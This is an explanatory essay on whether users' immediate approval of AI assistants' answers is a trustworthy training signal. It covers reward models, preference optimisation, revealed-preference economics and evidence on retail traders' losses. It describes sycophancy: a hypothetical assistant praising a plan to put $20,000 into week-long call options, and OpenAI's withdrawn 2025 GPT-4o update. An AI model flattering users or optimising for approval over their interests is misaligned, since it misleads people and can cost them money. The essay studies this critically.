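# Is in-the-moment user approval a trustworthy training signal for AI assistants?

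## How user approval becomes a training signal

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in two rounds. The first round, on a very large body of text, produces a model that can continue almost any piece of writing, including bad advice. The second round, called post-training, trains the model to answer questions and follow instructions. It draws partly on people's reactions to the model's own answers, such as ratings, choices between two replies, and signs that a user came back. Developers use these reactions because they are plentiful and cost little to collect, and because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. The reactions also come quickly, usually before the user has found out whether the answer was any good.

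Suppose a user with $20,000 in savings asks an assistant to support a plan to put all of it into call options on a single technology share. These contracts give the user the right to buy the share at a fixed price until they expire, in this case in about a week. If the share is below that price when they expire, the user loses the full $20,000. The assistant replies that the plan is bold and well thought out, adds a few tips on choosing the fixed price, and wishes the user luck. The user presses thumbs-up, so the developer has a record of a good answer before the user has even placed the order.

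That thumbs-up is in-the-moment approval, a user's positive reaction to an answer before anyone knows its consequences. *Are you the customer, or the product?*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit LawZero, gives a similar example, in which a user wants to quit their job and day-trade after three profitable months. LawZero wrote three possible replies. One asks open questions and offers a daily check-in. Another declares that the user clearly has a real edge. The third points out that three months is too short to tell skill from luck, and asks how the user's returns after tax and fees compare with holding an index. The third reply is plainly the most useful, but LawZero expects the confident, pleasant one to score better. The essay illustrates this but does not measure it.

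### What developers collect

| Kind of data | What it records | When |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating or emoji reaction | One user liked or disliked one answer | Usually on reading it, if at all |
| Pairwise choice | Which of two answers a user would rather have | While both are on the screen |
| Accepted suggestion | A user kept a proposed line of code, sentence or edit | At the keystroke, before the code runs or the email goes out |
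| Continued use | A user sent another message, or came back | Minutes to weeks later |
| Comparison by a paid rater | Which answer a contractor thinks better for somebody else | During a work session, from the text alone |

Ratings are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot received the heart-shaped "Love" reaction. These reactions were concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. A dataset of ratings therefore reflects the people who rate and their moods when they do. Someone who asks about options, gets a cautious answer and closes the window may leave no rating.

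Continued use is the only kind of data in the table that can arrive after some of the consequences, but it is hard to interpret. A user who has lost half their savings might leave, or might come back to ask how to win the money back.

Han and colleagues at Meta used retention to choose among the other signals. They tested whether users' first-day reactions predicted who would still be active between days 8 and 14, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. A rise of ten percentage points in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. This was part of their case for training on hearts. But the analysis checks one form of approval against another and doesn't measure whether the conversations did users any good. The team called the heart a practical proxy, meaning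 something one measures in place of what one cares about.

Paid raters are even further removed from an answer's consequences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors had passed a screening test and were told to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they could still get it wrong because they had not written the prompts themselves. For a while the contractors also marked whether an answer was potentially harmful, but OpenAI dropped that question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. Similarly, a contractor judging the options answer could see that it is friendly, fluent and on topic, but could not see the account balance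 a week later and would not lose any money.

### From choices to scores

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a trained language model so that it produces more of the answers people prefer. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way in three steps. First, contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Next, for about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI split each ranking into pairs (nine answers make 36) and used them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Finally, OpenAI used the reward model's scores to train the assistant further on 31,000 prompts, with no human judging the individual answers.

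The reward model needs a rule connecting scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the standard starting point. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength and that people's choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

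P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Suppose A, the encouraging answer about the options, has a score of 2.0 and B, a cautious answer, has a score of 0.5. The difference r_B − r_A is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability that a person picks A is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the scores.

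In practice, the developer knows the choices and has to find the scores. The reward model is typically a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible under the formula. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. With the scores above, a rater who picks the encouraging answer produces a small penalty (0.20). A rater who picks the cautious answer produces a large one (1.70), which pushes the two scores closer together. If 82 raters in 100 pick the encouraging answer, the gap settles near 1.5 regardless of how much they know about options, because the formula doesn't include the reasons for their choices.

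A thumbs-up or a heart applies to a single answer, so there is no pair to compare. Han and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on a million examples to estimate the probability that an answer would receive a heart. Each answer with a heart counted as 1 and each answer without one as 0. Because hearts are so scarce, the team raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10%. The zeros include answers that annoyed someone and a far larger number that nobody reacted to.

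### From scores to a changed assistant

In reinforcement learning, the assistant answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm changes the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the algorithm maximizes the average score minus β times a measure of the drift, where β is a number the developer picks. They include the penalty because a reward model is only reliable on answers similar to those it learned from.

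In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe how training that fully optimises this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the encouraging and cautious answers are the only two available and start out equally likely. With the score gap of 1.5 and β at 0.5, the odds become exp(3), about 20 to 1, so the assistant encourages the user 95% of the time. With β at 1.5, it does so 73% of the time. An 82% majority among raters can therefore become a larger or smaller majority in the assistant's behaviour, depending on β, which has nothing to do with options or savings.

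The same equation allows a shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues named direct preference optimization. Solving the equation for the score gives β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model has become to give that answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores, so the prompt term cancels, leaving a formula for people's choices in terms of the assistant's own probabilities. The developer can then train directly on stored pairs, raising the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

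Direct preference optimization is simpler to run because it needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers during training. In the ideal two-answer case, it reaches the same 20 to 1 result as training with a reward model. It doesn't fix a bad signal, because it depends just as much on who chose between the answers and what they knew.

### What developers relied on in 2025 and 2026

Developers don't publish their full training methods, but they have published enough to show that user ratings are one of several inputs. The most candid account followed a failed update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

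According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines many reward signals, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's specification of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added another signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before that post, OpenAI described thumbs data as a way to teach models to apply the Spec's principles and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

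User approval also affects which model versions developers release. Before a release, OpenAI tests the new version on a small share of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. It launched the April update because of good results on these measures, despite doubts from some of its expert testers. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that, across ten model versions, the average predicted-heart score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. They recommended checking this score before release, alongside scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety. A developer could remove ratings from training and still select for approval by releasing whichever version users like best.

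The 2026 documents emphasize written specifications. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target to train toward and test against, and states an intention to optimize for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". It adds that no single method teaches everything in the Spec. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits reasoning, which the company trains by reinforcement learning, with helping the model follow its guidelines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (subject to opt-outs), text generated by other AI models, and examples of real work made by professionals, but has no entry for ratings.

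Anthropic's position looks similar. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes post-training aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, the company's written statement of how the model should behave, and mentions crowd workers who help through "preference selection". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists preference data for reinforcement learning. According to the summary, chats may also be used for training when a user presses a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise allows it. This gives Anthropic permission to use the chat, but the company does not specify whether the thumb then counts as a score.

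Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) judged in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from Anthropic, that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, alongside material that models generate from specifications and constitutions. They also noted that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. In their own data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that risked distorting their judgement.

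Two other sources of reward don't require a person to react to each answer. In AI feedback, a model compares or grades answers using written instructions. In automatic checking, a program compares a mathematical result with the known solution or runs tests on code.

None of these documents gives the weight of user ratings in a current model. The closest evidence is Meta's experiment. Han and colleagues held the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and set the weight on predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, the highest setting raised hearts by 28%, from about 1.0 to 1.3 per thousand messages, while the helpfulness score fell. So a modest weight can have a visible effect, at least on one company's model in 2025.

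Its importance probably varies a great deal by subject. A test suite can show whether code works, but no check can settle the options question on the day the user asks it. Even the result a week later would prove little, because reckless bets sometimes make money. For advice like this, a developer has to rely on a grader's application of a written specification and on people's judgement of how the answer reads.

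### What would make the signal trustworthy

A training signal is trustworthy if training the assistant to raise it also serves the user's interests. Correlation with good advice isn't enough, because training can weaken that correlation. Thumbs-up ratings might track good advice quite well across the answers an assistant gives today, but stop doing so once the assistant is trained to get more of them.

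The definition leaves open what a user's interests are, and there are three standards for judging them. Under revealed preference, a person's choices show what they prefer, so buying the options is evidence that the user wanted the gamble. Under reflective endorsement, the standard is what the person would approve of if they were informed and had thought it over, for instance after learning how often such contracts expire worthless. Under welfare, the standard is how well the person's life goes, which may differ from what they choose or endorse, so the lost savings can count against the assistant's answer even if the user never regrets the trade.

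## When a choice is evidence of a person's interests

Of the three standards, revealed preference gives a developer the best reason to trust approval. If people's choices show what they prefer, then a thumbs-up, as a small choice, does too, and a developer who trains on it is giving people what they picked. Economists have worked on this idea since the 1930s and can say fairly exactly when choices reveal preferences.

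### What choices can reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson started the revealed preference programme in 1938. According to Beck's *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (2024), Samuelson wanted to rid economics of utility, which nobody could observe, and to build the theory of consumer demand on purchases alone.

This requires people to be consistent. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that someone who picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. Suppose a saver picks an index fund over a savings account. A week later the bank starts offering call options as well, and the saver picks the savings account. No single ranking of the three products can explain both choices, because the first puts the fund above the account and the second reverses that order.

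The weak axiom misses some inconsistencies. A saver might pick the fund over the account, the account over the call options, and the call options over the fund. These choices form a cycle, but they satisfy the weak axiom because no pair comes up twice. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker introduced a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of consistent choices.

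A reward model turns a finite list of choices into scores that predict new choices. But the Bradley–Terry formula used to train it treats inconsistent choices as noise, so training produces a ranking even if the people who made the choices had no consistent ranking.

Consistency is also a weak requirement, since a user who puts part of every pay cheque into call options and loses it every time still satisfies both axioms.

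### From a ranking to what is good for someone

Trusting approval therefore requires two claims, that people's choices reveal how they rank their options and that people are better off when they get what they rank higher. Data on choices can count against the first claim, but the second needs a different kind of argument. The economists Dalton and Ghosal point out that standard welfare economics assumes the second claim, treating the preferences inferred from a person's choices as identical to that person's best interests.

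There are good reasons to make that assumption. People know things about their own lives that outsiders don't. The user with $20,000 in savings may have a generous pension, or may enjoy a gamble enough to pay for it, and an assistant sees only the few paragraphs the user writes. The user also has to live with the result, and so has a motive to choose well.

Outsiders have their own biases and motives. A broker earns money from trades. A regulator gets blamed for people's losses but rarely for their missed gains. An AI developer would prefer to avoid news stories about lost savings, so it may train its assistant to be more timid than users want. A developer that overrides approval also replaces the judgement of millions of users with its own. Thoma (2020) counts humility about other people's interests as a point in favour of the choice-based approach.

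This argument seems right for much of what people ask assistants to do. If a user prefers the funny version of a wedding speech to the solemn one, nobody can judge better. The argument is weaker for the call options, because a user can know their own life well without knowing how often such contracts expire worthless.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that economists expected a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, opinion of what should be done and actual choices. Someone with no use for these distinctions, Sen wrote, "must be a bit of a fool". The four can easily differ. For example, a user might buy the call options out of loyalty to a friend who works at the company, while thinking the purchase unwise and expecting to lose money.

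The philosopher Daniel Hausman went further in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), where he called the notion of revealed preference unclear and recommended abandoning it. The main difficulty is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi will make bad predictions about Sam's next meal. Similarly, the same order for a one-week call option could come from a user who loves risk or from a cautious one who thinks the contract lasts until the share price recovers.

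A choice based on a mistaken belief can still show what a person wants if an observer knows about the belief. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin imagine someone who has just seen a coin land heads six times. This person chooses to receive blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and after six tails does the reverse. They explain that an observer who knows the person thinks the other side is "due" can conclude that the person prefers blueberries. An observer who thinks the person just likes betting on changes can't tell which fruit they prefer. Developers are better placed than most economists to make this kind of inference, because a conversation often contains the user's beliefs along with the thumbs-up.

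Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended the older approach by narrowing its aims. In their view, economics studies what people choose, "preference" describes patterns in those choices, and economists need not claim that the choices make anyone happier. *How mindless is standard economics really?* disputes this description of the field, arguing that standard economics already makes meaningful use of evidence other than choices. Even if Gul and Pesendorfer are right about economics, their defence doesn't help a developer decide what an assistant should do for people, because it leaves only a theory of which button users will press, with no claim that their choices benefit them.

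Hausman later took a milder position that is more useful here. *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* describes it as the view that policy-makers can sometimes treat people's choices as evidence of what is good for them without first settling what well-being is. On this view, approval can be strong evidence in some settings and almost worthless in others, so the practical problem is to tell which settings are which.

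### When the framing changes the choice

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a way to keep relying on people's choices when those choices are inconsistent. They separate the alternatives from the "ancillary conditions", which are circumstances of the choice such as its timing, the order of the alternatives or which one is the default. One alternative counts as better than a second only if the person never picks the second when both are available, whatever the conditions.

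Suppose a user holds $500 in an index fund and could move it into call options on a share. One morning the trading app sends no notification, and the user leaves the money alone. Another morning the app sends a phone notification that the share is "on the move", and the user makes the trade. The notification contains nothing the user couldn't already see in the app. If it contained new information, the change of mind wouldn't be inconsistent. The user could also make the same trade through a second broker at a much higher fee.

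| Alternatives | Without a notification | After a notification | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the trade, or keep the fund | Keeps the fund | Makes the trade | None |
| Trade at a $5 fee, or at a $50 fee | $5 fee | $5 fee | The $5 fee is better |

The method can therefore establish that the cheaper trade is better than the expensive one, but not whether the user should trade at all. Counting how often the user made each choice wouldn't settle that question, even if they kept the fund on 29 mornings and traded on one.

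A reward model would turn the same behaviour into a score. If the user made the trade on 60 mornings out of 100, the Bradley–Terry formula would put the trade about 0.4 points ahead of the fund. If the app had sent fewer notifications, the fund might have come out ahead, so the score would partly measure the app's notification schedule. Experiments on trading-app features have tested how much such prompts can change what people do.

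Bernheim and Rangel proved that their relation never ranks options in a circle, so any finite set has at least one option that no other is ranked above. The relation also never ranks another available option above one the person chose, and they showed that no other rule with this property makes finer distinctions. When framing has only small effects, the results are close to those of ordinary revealed preference. That supports trusting approval where wording and timing make little difference.

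Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst reach more verdicts by excluding choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. Nobody takes this as evidence that the visitors wanted to be hit by a car. Similarly, if a short quiz showed that the notification had led the user to overlook the expiry date, the analyst could exclude that morning's choice, leaving only the one that favours the fund.

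If the notification merely made the user excited, we can't exclude the choice for this reason. Some people would say the calm choice is the better guide, while others would say a person can properly appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel think choices alone can't resolve this disagreement. Asking the user which self to trust just adds another choice, which the user must also make in some frame of mind. Reflective endorsement has the same problem, because it gives priority to a person's considered view and so needs an argument for that priority.

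Even a clear verdict has limits, because the framework, as Bernheim describes it, defines welfare directly in terms of choice rather than well-being. For the user who loses part of every pay cheque, the verdict would clearly favour call options unless there was evidence that the user had misunderstood them.

### Users with two sets of preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to the host of a party where a guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, while the guest hopes somebody will take the bowl away.

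In their model, a user with an impulsive self and a deliberate self looks at a stream of items such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the deliberate self, until that self has had enough. After each item, the deliberate self wants to continue with probability q. To look at each item, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self and the user moves on to the next one without thinking about leaving. Otherwise, the deliberate self decides whether to stay.

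The average length of a visit, in items, is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the average net benefit to the deliberate self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In each formula, the term with q covers the items the user wanted, and the term with p covers the items that came after the user had had enough. If S would be negative, the deliberate self never opens the app.

Take v = 3 and W = 1. The platform then makes different changes to its content:

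| Content | q | p | Average items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 7 |
| Harder still | 0.8 | 0.909 | 15 | 0 |

The platform can measure the number of items but not the net benefit, so a rise from 5 to 8 looks like success in both cases, even though one change made the user better off and the other made them worse off. If the platform keeps making its content harder to put down, visits get longer until the net benefit reaches zero, and then the user stops using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in general, when only p changes, the content that produces the longest visits gives the user no net benefit.

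Visits can be misleading even when a person has no impulsive self. Someone may spend an hour on a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough, and an assistant could stretch an answer over eight messages in the same way. But Kleinberg and colleagues showed that engagement is a good proxy for a person's interests if none of the content is very hard to put down and all of it has roughly the same value. They also allow that tempting content can be good, since content that appeals to the impulsive self may also be worth more to the deliberate one.

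A platform can learn more by asking users how many items they had wanted to see. In the example, users whose visits last 8 items because the content is hard to put down would say about 5, while users whose interest really lasted that long would say 8. Surveys like this produce far too few answers to train on directly, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to decide how far to trust engagement.

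The model describes media feeds, so applying it to assistants is an analogy. It suggests that a thumbs-up for "bold and well thought out" could come from either self. It also depends on treating the deliberate self's preferences as the user's actual ones. Bernheim and Rangel don't do this, so they reach fewer conclusions.

### Why good predictions are not enough

The best recent evidence for learning from choices comes from an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026). In it, 267 people in the United States chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and then made 13 similar choices themselves. Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's earlier choices and another copy the written instructions, then checked how often each predicted the new choices. Participants had a reason to write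 good instructions because the agents' picks could determine their bonuses.

The agent with the choices was right 74% of the time, the agent with the instructions 71%, and an agent that knew nothing about the participant 65%. As few as two well-selected choices were as informative as the instructions. The instructions seem to have been less useful because of how they were written, since accuracy rose to 73% when Claude wrote them after seeing the participant's choices. The results were similar with GPT-5.4.

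Individual results varied a lot around the average. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. People were also poor at telling which would work better for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not statistically distinguishable from chance.

This counts in favour of approval data, because a developer who replaced it with users' written accounts of what they want would lose some information in this setting. But Ellis and Huang measured success by whether the agent matched the participant's later choices. An agent that learned to buy call options every payday would score 100% on that measure for the user who keeps losing money on them.

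Some of the lottery pairs show the problem on a small scale. In one, participants chose between a certain prize and an 80% chance of a larger one. In another, they chose between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger one. Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, dividing both chances by four shouldn't change anyone's preference. But people often choose the certain prize in the first pair and the larger prize in the second. About three quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of this general kind. An agent gets credit for predicting an inconsistency whether it reflects a mistake or a reasonable preference for certainty.

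Lotteries are also a favourable setting for treating choices as evidence of a person's interests. The participants knew all the odds, saw each lottery's average payment, and received no praise for their picks. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that where stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because people give too much weight to the present, a person's "true preferences may be unclear". Developers then have to decide which an agent should follow, and current models already differ. When a participant's choices and instructions pointed to different lotteries, agents given both followed the instructions 67% of the time when they ran on Claude and 49% when they ran on GPT-5.4.

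### A checklist for approval

Approval is good evidence of a user's interests when four conditions hold. All four usually hold for a wedding speech, but possibly none do for the reply about the call options.

1. The user is informed. They know the facts that the advice depends on, such as when the contract expires and what happens to the money if the share price doesn't rise. A developer can test this with a short question, or look for false beliefs in the conversation.

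2. The framing does not drive the choice. The user would still approve of the same advice tomorrow, in a plainer tone, or without a notification. To check, a developer can vary the tone, order and timing while keeping the substance the same. If approval flips, Bernheim and Rangel's method gives no verdict, and the developer shouldn't let the more common framing decide.

3. The user foresees the consequences. This takes more than knowing the facts. Someone can know that a contract expires on Friday without having thought about paying next month's rent. Approval is most reliable when the consequences are already on the screen, as with the layout of a table, or when the user has been through the same kind of decision many times and seen how it turned out.

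4. The assistant has not shaped the judgment. A shopper usually knows whether they like apples before reaching the fruit stall. An assistant's answer, by contrast, can supply the very beliefs that the user then relies on to rate it. A user who thinks the plan is well thought out because the assistant said so adds no independent evidence by pressing thumbs-up. A developer can ask for the user's opinion of the plan before the assistant replies, or show the plan without the praise to a comparable user.

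## What retail traders choose and what it costs them

Someone who puts $20,000 into call options has far more at stake than someone who presses thumbs-up on an AI's answer. Retail investors, private individuals who trade with their own money, choose to make trades like this every day. They risk their own savings, so they have a reason to think first. Their brokers record every order, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember or admit to.

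Researchers can also calculate what these choices cost. An investor who bought shares in three companies in 1991 could have bought a fund that tracks the whole market that same morning, and anyone can look up what that fund returned. There is no such record of the life someone would have had in a different career or town.

A trader may want something other than money, so a financial loss doesn't prove that trading was bad for them. But the loss is what they paid, and anyone who defends the choice has to explain what the trader got in return.

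### Six years at a discount broker

In *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth*, Barber and Odean (2000) studied households that managed their own investments through a large American discount broker. They had records for 78,000 households and focused on the 66,465 that held ordinary shares at some point between 1991 and 1996. The median household had about $16,000 in shares, spread over two or three companies.

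For each month, the two economists looked up the subsequent returns on the shares each household held at the start. They then subtracted the household's trading costs, made up of commissions and the bid–ask spread (the gap between a share's buying price and its lower selling price). They sorted the households into five groups by how much of their portfolio they replaced each month. The average household replaced about 75% of its shares in a year. The most active fifth replaced more than 250%, equivalent to replacing the whole portfolio more than two and a half times.

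| Investor | Return per year | $10,000 after six years |
|---|---|---|
| Least active fifth, after costs | 18.5% | $27,700 |
| The market | 17.9% | $26,900 |
| Average household, after costs | 16.4% | $24,900 |
| Most active fifth, after costs | 11.4% | $19,100 |

The market's return is a fair comparison even though investors can't buy the market for free, because a Vanguard index fund returned 17.8% a year over the same period. Active trading cost the households in the bottom row about $7,700 for every $10,000 they started with.

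Those households still nearly doubled their money. Someone who opened a statement in early 1997 and saw that $10,000 had grown to $19,100 could easily conclude that trading was going well. The statement didn't show the additional $7,700 that a duller choice would have given them.

Most of the gap came from trading costs. Before costs, the most and least active households earned almost the same returns. Buying a share and later selling it cost about 4% on average for trades above $1,000, or about 2.4% when the average is weighted by trade size. At 2.4%, buying and selling two and a half times a year costs 6 percentage points, close to the 6.5 points by which the most active households trailed the market.

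Poor stock selection also lowered returns. For simplicity, Barber and Odean had treated every trade as if it took place at the end of the month. When they used the actual dates, they found that the shares people bought lagged the market by about half a percentage point between the purchase and the end of the month. Correcting for the dates would lower the returns of the most active fifth of households by about another 1.8 points a year, compared with 0.3 points for all households.

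In *Do Investors Trade Too Much?*, Odean (1998) used 10,000 accounts at a discount broker to test whether the shares people bought beat the shares they sold by enough to cover the cost of the trade. On average, the shares they bought did worse than the ones they sold, even in trades with no obvious other purpose, such as raising cash or saving tax. An investor who picked shares at random would have paid the same commissions, but wouldn't have been expected to swap better shares for worse ones.

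These were customers of American brokers in a strong market, but the same two economists later found losses in Taiwan too. With Yi-Tsung Lee and Yu-Jane Liu, they studied a complete record of trading on Taiwan's stock exchange from 1995 to 1999. In a 2009 paper, they estimated that trading cost private investors as a group 3.8 percentage points a year, a total equal to 2.2% of Taiwan's GDP. Institutions such as banks and funds gained 1.5 points a year from their trading.

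### Selling winners and keeping losers

Investors also tend to sell shares that have gained and keep shares that have lost, a pattern economists call the disposition effect. Because most people have more winners to sell in a rising market, Odean (1997), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, compared the number of winners and losers investors sold with the number they could have sold. By that measure, they were about one and a half times as likely to sell a winner as a loser.

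For Americans with taxable accounts, this is backwards, because selling a loser reduces the tax bill while selling a winner brings a tax payment forward. Odean checked whether the investors had some other good reason, such as keeping a balanced portfolio or avoiding the high cost of trading low-priced shares, and found none. The later performance of the shares didn't justify the sales either. Only in December, just before the tax year ended, did people sell losers as readily as winners, so at least some of them knew about the tax advantage but acted on it only when the deadline was close.

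Researchers agree less on why people do this. Barber and Odean (1999), in *The Courage of Misguided Convictions*, adopted an older explanation based on regret, that investors keep a losing share to put off admitting a mistake. But Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, found that the chance of a sale rises with the size of the gain or the loss. Among recent purchases, people were much more likely to sell a big loser than a small one. If people simply hated to take a loss, the chance of a sale should jump as soon as a share goes from slightly down to slightly up, but the study found little sign of that. People may instead be trading because their beliefs about the company have changed. If so, they still pay the tax, but it is weaker evidence about their feelings.

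### Day traders in Brazil, option buyers in India

Commissions have fallen a long way since the 1990s, which could raise hopes that cheap trading has solved the problem. Much of the most active retail trading now involves contracts whose value depends on shares.

In *Day Trading for a Living?*, Chague, De-Losso and Giovannetti (2019) followed everyone who began day trading futures on Brazil's main share index between 2013 and 2015. A future is an agreement to buy or sell at a fixed price on a later date, and a day trader opens and closes positions within a single day. Of those who kept going for more than 300 days, 97% lost money, 1.1% earned more than the Brazilian minimum wage, and 0.5% earned more than a bank teller's starting salary.

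The 97% figure covers only the small minority who kept trading. LeCompte's *Day Trading a Bust?* puts the number of people who started at 19,646, and BloombergQuint's *Day Traders in Brazil Study Would've Done Better With 9-to-5 Job* puts the number who lasted at 1,551, so about 92% gave up before 300 sessions. Because losses tend to drive people out, one would expect those who lasted to be unusually good, which makes their results more striking.

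The largest current record comes from India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). *Profitability of Individual Traders in the Equity Derivatives Segment (FY25–FY26)* (Patankar and Rath, 2026) uses client records from 15 large brokers, covering about 90% of the private individuals who trade options and futures on Indian shares. In the year to March 2026, 7.86 million of these people traded, and 87.7% of them lost money. As a group, the traders lost about 917 billion rupees, an average of 117,000 rupees each.

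Many of them made bets much like the one in our running example. About 93% traded only options. In options on share indices, the largest category, contracts expiring the same day made up 59% of trading by value, and contracts expiring within a week made up 97%.

The share of traders who lost money was even higher in the four previous years, between 90% and 92%. Patankar and Rath warn against reading the drop to 87.7% as progress, because a fifth of the traders had left the market. They also cite high loss rates elsewhere, from about two thirds of American retail currency accounts in a typical quarter to 89% of French investors in currencies and similar leveraged products over four years. The products and methods differ too much to rank these rates.

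Even before costs, 82.1% of traders in India lost money. Outlook Money, an Indian personal finance magazine, reported that fees and taxes pushed a further 440,000 people from profit into loss. In total, the traders paid about ₹250 billion in costs, a little over a quarter of what they lost. Most of the rest went to the people on the other side of their trades. Before costs, firms trading with their own money made about ₹440 billion and foreign investors made about ₹140 billion. Firms that used trading algorithms made nearly all of this money.

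SEBI published a second study of how these people trade on the same day. According to the press release, reprinted in TaxGuru's *SEBI Studies Retail Equity Derivatives Trading Trends FY25-FY26* (2026), around 90% of traders who continued after losing money two years in a row lost again the next year. The release adds that greater experience "was not associated with improved profitability".

The 90% is less informative than it sounds. Outlook Money's *The Longer You Trade F&O, The More Likely You Are To Lose* gives the figure for each year, and these can be set beside the loss rate for all traders:

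| Year to March | Lost again after two losing years | All traders who lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 91.6% | 91.1% |
| 2025 | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| 2026 | 90.0% | 87.7% |

Two losing years therefore hardly changed a trader's prospects, because those prospects were already terrible. Of the people who traded in all five years from 2021–22 to 2025–26, 65.6% lost money every year. If everyone's chance of losing each year had equaled that year's overall loss rate, regardless of earlier results, about 60% would have lost every year.

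A small group does seem to have real skill, or at least a better strategy. By the same calculation, chance alone would make fewer than one trader in 100,000 profitable in all five years, but one in 200 was. Traders who had made more than ₹1 million between 2021 and 2024 also had a 48% chance of a profit over the next two years, compared with 9% for traders in general.

### What the app adds

Traders make their choices in an app, usually one designed for a company that earns more when they trade more. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, tested how much an app's design affects those choices. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which more than 9,000 people used a simulated trading app. Some got a plain version, and others got a version with one of four extra features.

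One feature was a pop-up notification every 15 seconds. A typical message announced a company's recent gains and asked whether it was time to buy or sell. The notifications also interrupted participants' alternative task, the dull work of transcribing text. Participants who got the notifications traded 11% more often than those with the plain app.

Another feature awarded points for buying shares, and more points meant a better chance of winning £10. The prize was worth an average of 0.1p to each of the around 10,000 participants, but the feature raised the number of trades by 12%.

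The other two features, flashing red and green prices and a leaderboard of successful traders, had no statistically significant effect on the number of trades. None of the four features made people's final portfolios significantly riskier. However, notifications and the prize draw raised the proportion of trades in risky investments, by 8% and 6%. There was some evidence that these two features affected women's trading more than men's.

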